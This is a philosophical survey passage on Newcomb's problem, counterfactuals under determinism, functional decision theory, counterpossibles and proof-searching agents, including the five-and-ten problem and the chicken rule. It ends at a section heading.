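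Some philosophers doubt that an agent facing such a Predictor has a decision to make. J. L. Mackie went further in a 1977 paper. In a passage that thiagovscoelho quotes, he says that Newcomb's problem, as intended, is a kind of situation that "simply cannot occur". *Newcomb's problem* uses diagrams like Mackie's to illustrate how different explanations of the Predictor's accuracy lead to different rational choices. White squares mark events that are open to the player's deliberation, black squares mark events that aren't, and arrows mark causes.

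We can use these diagrams to express a doubt like Mackie's. If the Predictor succeeds because Joe's character has already settled what he will do, we may want to color his choice black, but then he has nothing to deliberate about. If we color it white and the forecast still always matches, we may want to draw an arrow from the choice back to the forecast, and then he should take one box.

According to thiagovscoelho, José Luis Bermúdez argued that Newcomb's problem is no longer a decision problem if we interpret it as Ahmed does, to make it parallel to real life. This could happen when the predictor is infallible, because Joe can then only take one box if the box is full, and can only take both if it is empty. *Newcomb's paradox* reports a similar view, that the problem contradicts itself because it presents a choice for people to debate, but its perfect predictor leaves them no free choice.

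These doubts seem to rely on the reading of "could" that holds the exact past fixed. Joe's character settles his choice through his deliberation, so he can still deliberate about a choice that is settled in advance. He would have chosen differently if he had had suitably different beliefs or desires, which is all that Schwarz requires. If determinism alone left people with no decisions to make, no deterministic agent would have any, including those whose acts nobody predicts. Gary Drescher compares Newcomb's problem to a rational agent in a deterministic universe deciding whether to cross a street that may be busy. Nobody would tell her not to bother looking for traffic because the past has already settled whether she will cross. Drescher uses the comparison to argue for one-boxing, but one can accept its starting point without accepting that conclusion.

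*Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (Schmidt, 1998) answers the charge that the game is physically impossible by describing a classical, deterministic universe where people could play it. The Predictor is a collection of beings many orders of magnitude smaller than the player. They measure the particles in his body so accurately that they can predict his choice. The player can still think the problem over, because the particles they measure include those in his brain. But if he had chosen differently, either some of those particles would have been in a different state beforehand, or they would have moved in a way that the actual laws of nature don't allow.

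## Whether the past or the laws would have been different

Schmidt's either/or applies to every deterministic agent, including those whose acts nobody predicts. Suppose determinism is true and Joe takes both boxes. It seems that if he had taken only one, either the early universe or the laws of nature would have been different. But it is also natural to say that his choice makes no difference to either.

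Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents this as a puzzle about four claims, closely following the philosopher Cian Dorr. For Joe, they are:

1. If Joe had taken one box, nothing would have violated the actual laws of nature.
2. If Joe had taken one box, the universe would have begun in the same state.
3. If Joe had taken one box, something that is actually true would have been false.
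4. If two things would have been the case, then so would anything that necessarily follows from them.

Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true. The actual initial state and the actual laws together guarantee everything that happens, including Joe's taking both boxes. Suppose that if Joe had taken one box, the initial state and the laws would have been the same, and whatever follows from them would also have been true. Then everything that is actually true would still have been true if he had taken one box, which contradicts the third claim.

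Few people want to say that nothing would have been different. In a deterministic world, nothing would then depend on what anyone does, and CDT would rate every option equally. David Lewis denied that the laws would have held, and Dorr denies that the initial state would have been the same. Gallow accepts that the laws would have held and that the initial state would have been the same, but rejects the principle about what follows from them.

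### Lewis's small miracle

In "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979), Lewis ranked the similarities that make one world nearer than another:

1. It is most important to avoid big, widespread violations of the actual laws.
2. Next, particular facts should match exactly over as much of space and time as possible.
3. Next, it is important to avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
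4. Approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all.

On this ranking, matching our past exactly matters more than avoiding a small violation of our laws. In the 2010 preprint *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed illustrates this with Richard Nixon, who doesn't press the button on his washing machine. In the nearest worlds where he does, history matches ours until shortly before he presses it. Then perhaps a neuron fires that didn't fire in our world, Nixon presses the button, and events follow our laws from then on. A second small violation couldn't make later history match ours again, because removing every trace of the wash would take a large, widespread violation.

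Lewis called the small violation a "miracle". He thought a world's laws are always true in that world, so the miracle breaks our laws but not those of the world where it happens.

CDT relies on this sense of "would", because the miracle that made Joe take one box would come after the Predictor had left. Philosophers have criticized the details of Lewis's ranking, and Adam Elga argued in 2000 that it doesn't imply a matching past. Many still accept that the past would match in the case of ordinary acts.

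On the account Lewis gave in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), Joe would not need a supernatural power to take one box. Lewis distinguished the ability to do something such that, if you did it, there would have been a violation of the laws, from the ability to break a law, by an act that either is a violation or causes one. He thought that a deterministic agent can have the first ability but not the second. The miracle would come before Joe's act and help to cause it, and picking up one box is an ordinary movement that causes no violation. Someone who could make a stone fly faster than light would have the second ability.

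This seems a good defense of Joe's freedom, but it leaves a problem for decision theory. Gibbard and Harper's formula takes account of whatever *would* be true if Joe acted, whether or not his act would cause it. So if an agent has bet on what the laws are, a miracle that she wouldn't cause can still affect what the formula recommends.

### Dorr's slightly different past

In "Against Counterfactual Miracles" (2016), Dorr argues that if you had chosen differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been different, all the way back to the beginning. One attraction of this view is that it gives ordinary choices less significance for physics than Lewis's account does. Gallow observes that, on Lewis's account, choosing not to read Gallow's paper would have had profound implications for our best theories of physics.

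On Dorr's view, the past needn't have been very different. The changes could be microscopic and have no visible effects until shortly before the act, so the view doesn't automatically support one-boxing. If the Predictor looks only at broad features of Joe's brain, the scan might have come out the same. But Schmidt's tiny beings measure every particle, so they might well have noticed the difference and predicted one-boxing. A causal theorist who used Dorr's counterfactuals would then have reason to take one box.

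### Betting on the past

Ahmed's preprint describes a bet that causes trouble for CDT if the past would have stayed the same. Billy tells Suzie that he has written down a claim, P:

*The state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that Suzie will now lower her hand.*

Suzie accepts one bet on P by raising her hand and another by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
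|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie is certain that determinism is true. She therefore knows that if she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1, and that if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. It seems obvious that she should lower it.

On Lewis's account, the world on that distant Christmas Day would have been the same whatever Suzie did, so P would have been equally true or false. If her credence in P is p, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility, then:

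U(raising) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(lowering) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising her hand is $9 better whatever p is. But if she raises it, she can win only if a miracle happens. Ahmed points out that she would in effect be betting, at ten to one, that something will break the laws of nature within five minutes, although she is certain that nothing will.

On Dorr's account, if Suzie raised her hand, the past would have been one that led her to raise it, and P would be false. If she lowered it, P would be true. CDT then assigns a utility of −1 to raising and 1 to lowering, which is the sensible answer.

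A two-boxer might reply that Suzie's case is just Newcomb's problem with an infallible Predictor, where she already accepts that two-boxers end up poorer. Ahmed answers that many thoughtful people take both boxes even then, whereas everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, thought Suzie should lower her hand. The causal theorists agreed, but insisted that their theory also implies this.

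Someone could also say that Suzie isn't free if determinism is true, so decision theory doesn't apply to her. Ahmed replies that the same problem arises with chancy laws. Suppose there are two bets on the same fact about the distant past. The laws give the first a 20% chance of winning $3 and an 80% chance of losing $1, and the second an 80% chance of winning $1 and a 20% chance of losing $3. The first loses 20 cents on average and the second gains 20 cents. But CDT recommends the first, because it pays $2 more whichever way that fact turned out.

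### Betting on the laws

In a 2013 paper, Ahmed gave a simpler example. Suppose Suzie is 90% confident in L, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature. She has to say whether L is true, and she cares only about being right. She can't influence whether L is true, and her answer is no evidence either way. Surely she should say that L is true.

Lewis's account leads to the opposite recommendation. Suppose L is true and Suzie is going to affirm it. If she had denied it instead, there would have been a miracle, so L would have been false and her denial correct. If L is true and she is going to deny it, then if she had affirmed it, L would have been false and she would still have been wrong. And if L is false, as she thinks is 10% likely, we can assume it would have been false whatever she said.

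Let r be her credence that she will affirm L. The probability that she would be right is then 0.9r if she were to affirm it, and 0.9r + 0.1 if she were to deny it. Denial therefore has the higher probability of being right, by a margin equal to her credence that L is false, however small. As Schwarz notes in *Decision-making under determinism*, by denying L she would be signaling something she is confident is false. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he considers this case and the bet on the past a powerful challenge to CDT.

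Dorr's account gives the right answer again, because L would still be true if Suzie denied it. But it has its own problem cases, such as a bet that Gallow adapts from Ahmed, in which Suzie is certain that the universe began in a particular state, c.

| | The universe began in state c | It began in another state |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $10 | $0 |
| Second bet | $1 | $11 |

She should take the first bet, which is sure to pay $10. But if the past would have been different, she will think that switching from the first bet to the second would have got her $11, and that switching from the second to the first would have got her nothing. So CDT recommends the second bet, which is sure to pay $1.

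Dorr thinks such cases are too outlandish for us to trust our judgments about them. He has a point, because nobody could be certain of the exact initial state of the universe, whereas plenty of people are confident in a theory of physics. But Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a bet that doesn't require such knowledge. It has the same prizes as Billy's bets, but it is on the claim that the laws, combined with the state the world was *actually* in at noon yesterday, determine that Suzie lowers her hand. If the laws would have been the same whatever she did, so would the claim's truth value, since "actually" refers to the real world. On that assumption, raising her hand looks $9 better than lowering it, even though raising it is sure to lose $1.

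A defender of Dorr who dismisses Kment's bet because of the word "actually", as in the example of the walk in the rain, should be equally suspicious of Billy's, since Billy's claim also refers to the *actual* laws.

### Elga's proof

So far, each account of "would" has failed in some bets. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no account that works in broadly the same way would solve the problem. His proof covers *suppositional* theories, which rate each act by its average payoff, weighted by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she performs it. EDT, Gibbard and Harper's theory and Lewis's theory are all suppositional.

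The proof uses two problems. In one, Suzie can endorse a deterministic theory, D, by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down. She cares only about being right, and her credence in D is above one half, so she should raise her hand.

In the other problem, H is the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand. She has the same credences as before. She very much wants H to be true and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. H corresponds to the million in the opaque box, and keeping her hand down to taking the extra $1,000. She can't influence what the world was like in 1900, so a two-boxer should tell her to keep her hand down.

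P_raise is her probability function on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P_down is her probability function on the supposition that she keeps it down. A theory recommends endorsing D only if P_raise(D) is greater than P_down(not D). It recommends keeping her hand down in the other problem, however much more she cares about H than about her hand, only if P_raise(H) is no greater than P_down(H).

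If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true. If H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false. It follows that:

P_raise(D) ≤ P_raise(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D)

This contradicts the requirement for endorsing D, so no suppositional theory can give both recommendations. EDT recommends raising her hand in both problems, while Lewis's counterfactuals favor keeping it down in both.

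Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds both recommendations attractive and doesn't choose between them, or between them and suppositional theories. He mentions the possibility of letting the supposition vary with the problem, so that Suzie keeps the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she bets on the past. This would need a rule for problems that combine the two. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, also starts from the conflict between the laws and the distant past and looks to context.

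The proof assumes that Suzie has the same credences in both problems. She might not if she updates on what she expects to do, but that doesn't rescue Lewis's account. Even if she is nearly certain that she will endorse D, she should think that if she denied it, a miracle would make her denial correct.

### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Perhaps Suzie should ignore the possibility of winning $10 by raising her hand. Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* distinguishes counterfactuals that are relevant to deliberation from those that aren't. As Kment explains their rule, an agent should disregard an outcome of an act if she is certain that the act could have that outcome only by violating the actual laws, and then rescale the remaining probabilities. In Billy's bet, this leaves Suzie with a loss of $1 if she raises her hand and a gain of $1 if she lowers it.

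The rule doesn't help with the bet on the laws, because Suzie isn't certain that L is true. Williamson and Sandgren offer two remedies in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One allows impossible worlds, where Suzie acts differently even though the past and the laws are as they actually are. The other describes the bet using terms that refer to the same thing in every world. If she is betting on the laws *of the actual world*, a miracle in some other world doesn't make her wrong.

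Kment objects with a version of the bet on the past that adds a biased coin. Someone tossed it yesterday, out of Suzie's sight, with a 40% chance of heads. Suzie gets $1 if she wins and nothing if she loses. She wins by raising her hand if the past and the actual laws determine that she lowers it *or* the coin landed heads. She wins by lowering her hand if they determine that she lowers it *and* the coin landed tails.

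Since her act will be whatever the past and laws determine, raising her hand gives her a 40% chance of winning and lowering it gives her a 60% chance. But the laws allow her to win or lose with either act, so the rule excludes no outcome. If p is her credence that the past and laws determine that she lowers her hand, then under the theory raising it has a utility of 0.6p + 0.4 and lowering it has a utility of 0.6p, so the theory recommends raising it, which is the worse bet.

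The rule may also change what the theory recommends in Newcomb's problem. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the rule preserves two-boxing in every version. For example, if Joe is certain that the laws guarantee a correct forecast, he would apparently have to disregard the possibility of getting $1,001,000, which the dominance argument relies on.

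Joyce responded differently to a similar bet on the past, in which the agent is highly confident of determinism but not certain. He argued that if determinism is true, she has no real choice, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that it is false. Kment replies with a bet in which betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against determinism loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone almost certain of determinism should bet against it to win the dollar. Accepting that result seems unreasonable, even to preserve CDT's advice.

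### Kment's mixture of causal and evidential theory

Kment proposes that an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is possible given the facts her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. When Suzie considers raising her hand, she assumes that the past and the laws don't determine that she lowers it. Since she is certain of determinism, she concludes that P is false and that she would lose $1. By the same reasoning, she would win $1 by lowering her hand.

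If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts settle her choice, this rule agrees with EDT. If she is certain that they don't, it agrees with CDT. In between, the utility of an option A is a weighted average:

U(A) = s × (A's evidential value if they settle it) + (1 − s) × (A's causal value if they don't)

Here s is her credence that the unaffected facts settle the choice, given that they leave A possible.

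The theory usually tells Suzie to affirm L, but not always. Suppose that she thinks there are three possibilities:

- L is true and she is bound to deny it (60%).
- L is true and she is bound to affirm it (10%).
- L is false and her answer is open (30%).

To evaluate affirming L, she sets aside the possibility in which she is bound to deny L, which leaves a one in four chance that L is true. To evaluate denying L, she sets aside the possibility in which she is bound to affirm it, which leaves a one in three chance that L is false. Kment therefore recommends denying L, although she is 70% confident that L is true. He defends this result, but it is close to what seemed wrong with Lewis's answer.

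In Newcomb's problem, the theory can favor either choice. Suppose that the Predictor is right 99% of the time and that Joe thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If he is certain that the unaffected facts leave his choice open, one-boxing has a utility of 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If he is certain that they settle it, the utilities are 990,000 and 11,000, the same as in EDT. If he also thinks he is equally likely to take one box or two, one-boxing has the higher utility under Kment's formula once his credence that the unaffected facts settle his choice is above about 0.2%. A causal theorist who adopts the formula to deal with Ahmed's bets must therefore give up two-boxing unless she is almost certain that her choices are undetermined.

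Under the rule, a small change in Joe's beliefs can also reverse what he should do. If he is certain that the past and the laws make one of the two acts 99.99% likely but don't settle which he performs, he should take both boxes. If he becomes certain that they do settle it, he should take one. Kment replies that this is to be expected, because the assumption that an option is possible rules out nothing in the first case and a great deal in the second. That explains the reversal, but anyone who finds the reversal implausible may take it as a reason to doubt the rule.

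### Gallow's counterfactuals

Gallow thinks that neither the laws nor the initial state would have been different. He evaluates counterfactuals by intervening on the agent's choice in a causal model. Suzie's choice influences neither the initial state nor whether there is a miracle, so if she had chosen differently, the initial state would have been the same and there would still have been no miracle. On this approach, CDT recommends the sure $10 in the bet on state c. It also gives the sensible answer in a companion bet with the same prizes, where Suzie is certain that there are no miracles.

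Gallow avoids the contradiction by not putting the laws, the initial state and the choice in the same model. He requires that a model's variables can be set independently, and these can't be, because the actual laws and initial state together determine the choice. On his view, the laws would have stayed the same if you had chosen differently, and so would the initial state, but it doesn't follow that they would have stayed the same *together*. Elga's proof doesn't apply to this approach, because these counterfactuals don't combine into one set of probabilities for each act.

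An example from Thomas McKay and David Johnson makes this less strange. Suppose you could flip a coin but don't. You can't control whether it lands heads or whether it lands tails, since you have no way to ensure either result. But you can control whether it lands on neither side, because you can choose whether to flip it. So you can sometimes control a combination of two facts without controlling either one.

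Ahmed's original bet on the past is harder for Gallow to handle than Gallow's own version. Gallow works out what a choice influences by looking at worlds that aren't too different from ours, and he says it doesn't matter for his bets whether those worlds contain miracles or slightly different pasts. It seems to matter for Billy's claim P. If the nearby worlds contain miracles, P has the same truth value whatever Suzie does, and she should raise her hand according to CDT. If they have different pasts, P is false whenever she raises her hand and true whenever she lowers it. By Gallow's test, she then influences what the world was like in 10 million BC, which is the kind of result he wants to avoid.

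Gallow also discusses a choice between two bets on the combined claim that there are no miracles *and* the universe began in state c. The first bet pays $10 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the second pays $1 if it is true and $11 if it is false. Suzie is certain that the claim is true. Gallow's theory doesn't settle what would have happened if she had chosen differently, and he thinks it is unclear which bet she should take. He doesn't consider this a counterexample to CDT, because CDT will recommend whichever bet is objectively best once we know which counterfactuals are true. But Suzie already knows that the first bet will pay her $10 and the second only $1. It is hard to see why her choice should be less clear than when she bet on each half of the claim separately.

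## Supposing that an algorithm gives an output it does not give

If Suzie had raised her hand, the past or the laws might have been different, and either difference is possible. Functional decision theory (FDT), however, requires Joe to suppose something that is true in no possible world. If his decision function, given everything he knows, returns "two-box", then that is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. To evaluate one-boxing, he has to suppose that the same function returns "one-box" on the same input.

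A *counterpossible* is a counterfactual whose "if" clause is logically or mathematically impossible. Whichever act Joe chooses, under FDT he rates the other one by a counterpossible. FDT therefore works only if some counterpossibles are true and others are false.

### If everything follows

On the nearest-world account, every counterpossible is true by default. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates this with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. On this account, it is true that if he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, and also that if he had succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have recovered.

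*Vacuists*, such as Timothy Williamson, accept both conditionals because this keeps the logic of counterfactuals strong. *Non-vacuists* think the second is false. If the vacuists are right, FDT gives no usable advice, because it would be true both that the opaque box would be full if Joe's function returned "one-box" and that it would be empty if the function returned "one-box".

Mathematical practice seems to favor the vacuists. As Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory*, mathematicians who want to show that there is no largest prime suppose that there is one, then accept whatever they can derive, including a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, a rule logicians call the *principle of explosion*. Suppose that Joe's function returns "one-box" and also that it doesn't. Since it returns "one-box", either it returns "one-box" or pigs can fly. But it doesn't return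 "one-box", so pigs can fly.

Still, some counterpossibles seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If P were equal to NP, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. This conditional would still seem right after someone had proved that P ≠ NP.

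A useful account would have to explain why. For Joe, it would also have to specify what else changes when his function's output changes. The forecast should change, but the sum of $1,000 and $1,000,000 shouldn't. Since the Predictor can make mistakes, Joe needs probabilities and not just a list of truths.

Schwarz doubts that the probabilities would make sense. If Joe stays certain of elementary arithmetic while he supposes that his function returns "one-box", he is certain of facts that together entail that it doesn't. His probabilities then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that people reason fairly well about impossible suppositions, and that an agent only needs to answer a narrow range of questions, such as how this Predictor's forecast would change. Narrowing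 the range helps, but to answer even that one question, Joe must know what else would be true if his function gave a different output.

### A graph with a node for the algorithm

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein, then colleagues at MIRI, wanted to define the best available decision precisely, though they didn't expect anyone to be able to run the ideal procedure. They explain that designers of very capable AI systems will need to understand why a decision procedure works, because passing tests doesn't guarantee good decisions in new situations.

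The first attempt to make sense of this supposition adds logical links to a causal graph. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, the graph has arrows from a node for their shared algorithm to both players' acts. The agent then intervenes on that node, as in functional decision theory.

Soares and Fallenstein identify two obstacles. One is that nobody knows how to construct the graph from a description of the world. We would have to recognize the agent's algorithm even in a program written in another language or deliberately disguised. We would also have to represent players whose choices depend only partly on that algorithm. Suppose that the other player copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The agent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only the agent defects, and 0 if only the other player does. The expected value of cooperating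 is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and that of defecting is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent can do this calculation only if the graph shows that the other player's act depends both on the agent's algorithm and on a separate source of chance.

The other obstacle is that, even with a finished graph, we need to know how changing one algorithm's output would change the outputs of other algorithms. This is easy to work out for a program that copies the agent, but not for one that uses a rough model of the agent and never refers directly to the agent's algorithm. Equations in an ordinary causal graph specify how a change spreads, but we have no such equations for the "effect" of one mathematical fact on another.

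### Agents that search for proofs

An agent might avoid the graph by proving what follows from each of its possible outputs. *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a 2010 post, describes a simple agent that does this. *Controlling Constant Programs* credits the model to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent is a program that can read its own source code and that of its world. The world is also a program, which runs the agent and returns a payoff.

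In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the world program puts nothing in the opaque box if the agent returns 2, for two boxes, and $1,000,000 if it returns 1. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of this form:

agent() = a → world() = u

After the search, the algorithm returns the act with the highest payoff it found. It can easily prove that returning 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies $1,000, so it takes one box.

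The arrow here is the logician's *material conditional*, which is true whenever its "if" clause is false. Since the agent doesn't return 2, it is true that if it returns 2, it gets a billion dollars. This doesn't mislead the agent, because the agent can't prove it. If the agent could prove that it won't return 2, it could also prove that returning 2 yields any payoff. It would then return 2 to get the highest of these payoffs, making what it proved false. This can't happen as long as its axioms prove only truths. So the agent can examine an act that it is bound not to perform without running into the contradiction.

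The post presents this as a workable account of "could" for a deterministic agent. It makes progress on Salamon's puzzle but shows less about "would". As a commenter observed, if the agent proves that one act yields 5 and another yields 1,000, it takes the second and gets 1,000. The argument does not show that the agent would have got 5 by taking the first.

Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt is a more idealized procedure of the same kind. It starts with the best outcome and checks each act in turn for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the act leads to that outcome. If no act has such a proof, it moves on to the next best outcome. It chooses the first act for which it finds a proof. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either act yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. Nobody has to specify where the twin appears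 in the program, because the proof accounts for it.

The procedure relies on an imaginary device that reveals whether any given sentence has a proof, which is acceptable in a definition. More seriously, the procedure can't handle chance, because it looks for acts that guarantee an outcome. It also fails if the axioms are too weak to settle what would follow from an act, as they might be if other agents are searching for proofs about this one.

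The procedure can fail even in very simple cases when we use it to find the best act for some other program. Suppose that the program can return High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but always returns Low. We can prove that it doesn't return Med, so by explosion we can also prove that if it returns Med, it gets 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it selects Med as the best act. An agent that applies the procedure to itself avoids this mistake, for much the same reason as Slepnev's agent does. But an account of "would" that works only in the first person is incomplete, and it is hard to see why the right answer should depend on who is asking.

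### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible, so it should take the $10. But Benja Fallenstein noticed that an agent that searches for proofs about itself can reason validly and still take the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a version in which the agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields one amount and taking the $10 yields a smaller one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the following sentence, in which both conditionals are material:

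*If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing.*

To show that the agent will prove P, we need a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. In plain words, if a proof system can prove that *a proof of P would make P true*, then it can prove P itself. This is surprising, because one might expect a system to be able to vouch for its own proofs at no cost. The argument then goes as follows:

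1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it.
2. According to P, the $5 pays more, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true too, because its "if" clause is false.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, P is true.
6. The agent's own proof system can establish everything up to this point. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P.
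7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it yields nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More time to think doesn't help, since the agent has made no logical error. And because it never takes the $10, it never finds out what it would have got.

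This agent treats the $5 and the $10 differently. Slepnev's agent would keep searching, and if it could prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, it would also find a proof that taking it yields a fortune. But agents that treat the two alike can also fail. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers one that looks for a proof about each act and then takes the act with the higher payoff. The argument works against this agent if the agent knows its search order and would find "if I take the $10, I get nothing" before any other payoff for the $10. Without that knowledge, the argument fails. If it always worked, the agent could use a parallel argument to prove that it takes the $10, and it can't prove both.

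*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how a harmless-looking design choice could cause the problem. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof that the $10 is better has to work through that calculation, while the spurious proof for the $5 can skip it. An agent that tries the acts with shorter proofs first may then find the spurious proof. The post also describes an agent that carefully checks the proofs it accepts from an outside source. A malicious source can still get it to take the $5 using only valid proofs.

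Replacing proofs with probable guesses and rewarding the guesses for accuracy doesn't help. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for the first act and 5 for the second. An agent consults a source that assigns 99% probability to the claims that the first act yields 1 and that the second yields 5. So the agent performs the second act and gets 5. Both of the source's conditionals are true, the first because its "if" clause is false. To choose well, the agent needs correct conditionals about the acts it *doesn't* perform, and a record of true material conditionals doesn't provide them.

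### Doing what one has proved one won't do

Vladimir Nesov proposed what became the usual repair. Before comparing payoffs, the agent tries to prove, for each act, that it won't perform it. If it finds such a proof, it performs that act immediately. People who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe".

If the axioms prove only truths, the clause never takes effect. An agent that proved it wouldn't take the $10 would then take it, so the axioms would have proved a falsehood. The same holds for any other act. The agent therefore can't prove that it won't take the $10 and conclude from this that taking it yields nothing.

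Benson-Tilsen considers a class of simple agents that know their own search order and record the first payoff they can prove for each act. If such an agent could prove that it won't perform some act, it could prove any payoff for that act, and would record whichever payoff it checks first. Benson-Tilsen shows that the only search order that guarantees these agents the best result starts with the highest payoff for every act. This order has the same effect as Nesov's clause, because an act the agent could prove it won't perform would look like the best one. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure also checks the best outcome first.

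Benson-Tilsen doesn't find the repair satisfying, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. He also thinks it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the clause. And the clause is hard to adapt to probabilities. An agent could immediately perform any act it gives probability zero, but in the framework he considers, this may only ensure that every act has an infinitesimal probability. The agent could then condition on an act, but might mostly learn about the freak circumstances in which it performs that act.

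*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, and whose brain scans show that it is picturing a 5. The scans are strong evidence that it will choose 5, but the clause applies only to proofs. If we extended the clause to cover such evidence, the agent would take the $10 whenever a scan showed a 5, and the scans would no longer be good evidence of its choice.

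Spurious conditionals can also arise when the agent can't prove that it won't perform an act. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length might help separate genuine consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two possible acts. The first pays $10 if arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it isn't, and the second pays $5. The agent performs the first act only if it can prove that doing so yields $10.

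Suppose that the agent performs the first act. It must then have proved that the act yields $10, and it can also verify that it performs the act. These two facts together prove that arithmetic is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case the agent gets nothing. So it is provable that the agent gets nothing if it performs the first act. The agent in fact performs the second. Yet nearly everyone believes that arithmetic is consistent, so it seems that the agent *would* have got $10 from the first act.

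In this case arithmetic can't prove that the agent won't perform the first act, because that would require proving that some sentence has no proof, which would again establish consistency. There is therefore no such proof for Nesov's clause to detect, and we can't dismiss the conditional as the product of a shorter proof that its "if" clause is false.

### Is the impossible supposition necessary?

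Schwarz asks why Joe should suppose anything impossible. He could instead suppose *I am the kind of agent who takes one box in this situation*. This supposition is contingent, because some possible agents do take one box there. They may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an agent who follows FDT is certain that she does, and they hold this fixed in every supposition. Because of this assumption, supposing that she chooses differently means supposing that FDT gives a different output.

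Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that causal decision theorists imagine an impossible case, in which the decision function stays the same but the act differs. Schwarz replies that when he considers taking one box, he imagines a case where his decision function returns "one-box". No standard version of causal decision theory requires imagining more than that.

A similarly easy way out of the five-and-ten problem is to replace the agent with a program that simply takes the $10, run the world, and see what happens. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would give the right answers if the world responds only to which act the agent performs. He doesn't adopt it, because he wants to understand agents that can work out that some other program is a copy of themselves. Slepnev gave the same reason when a commenter asked what his proof search added. If the world contains a second program under another name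 that provably returns the same value, the proof search will find it, but simply replacing the first program will miss it.

Schwarz's suggestion works well for a functional decision theorist in the Predictor's case, but not in the twin's. If Joe had been the kind of agent who takes one box, the Predictor would have detected this and put the million in the opaque box. But if Joe had been a different kind of agent, his twin would still have been the same, so this supposition gives him no reason to cooperate. Like Salamon's innards agent, he would take one box but defect.

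She could extend the supposition to cover the twin. Let f be the function that Joe and his twin both compute, and let g be a function that agrees with f on every input except the present one, where g returns "cooperate". It is impossible for f to return "cooperate" if it in fact returns "defect", but it is possible for every machine that computes f to have computed g instead. This is much like MacDermott and colleagues' second kind of intervention, which changes how the same code translates on every machine. Schwarz asks whether a different output for one problem would bring different outputs for others. Under the extended supposition it wouldn't, because g differs from f on only one input.

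This seems to remove the contradiction, but not the problem of what else changes. Suppose that Joe is playing against a distant mathematician who has never examined him. She has proved a theorem about what f returns and will act on it. She doesn't compute f, so she isn't among the machines that we imagine computing g, and her theorem about f would still be true. For her choice to vary with Joe's, we have to add that she would have been studying g. We need a rule for when to add such things, and this is the same gap that Soares and Fallenstein found in the logical graph. A functional decision theorist can therefore give up impossible suppositions without losing much, but would still need an account of subjunctive dependence.

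### Uncertainty and layers of impossibility

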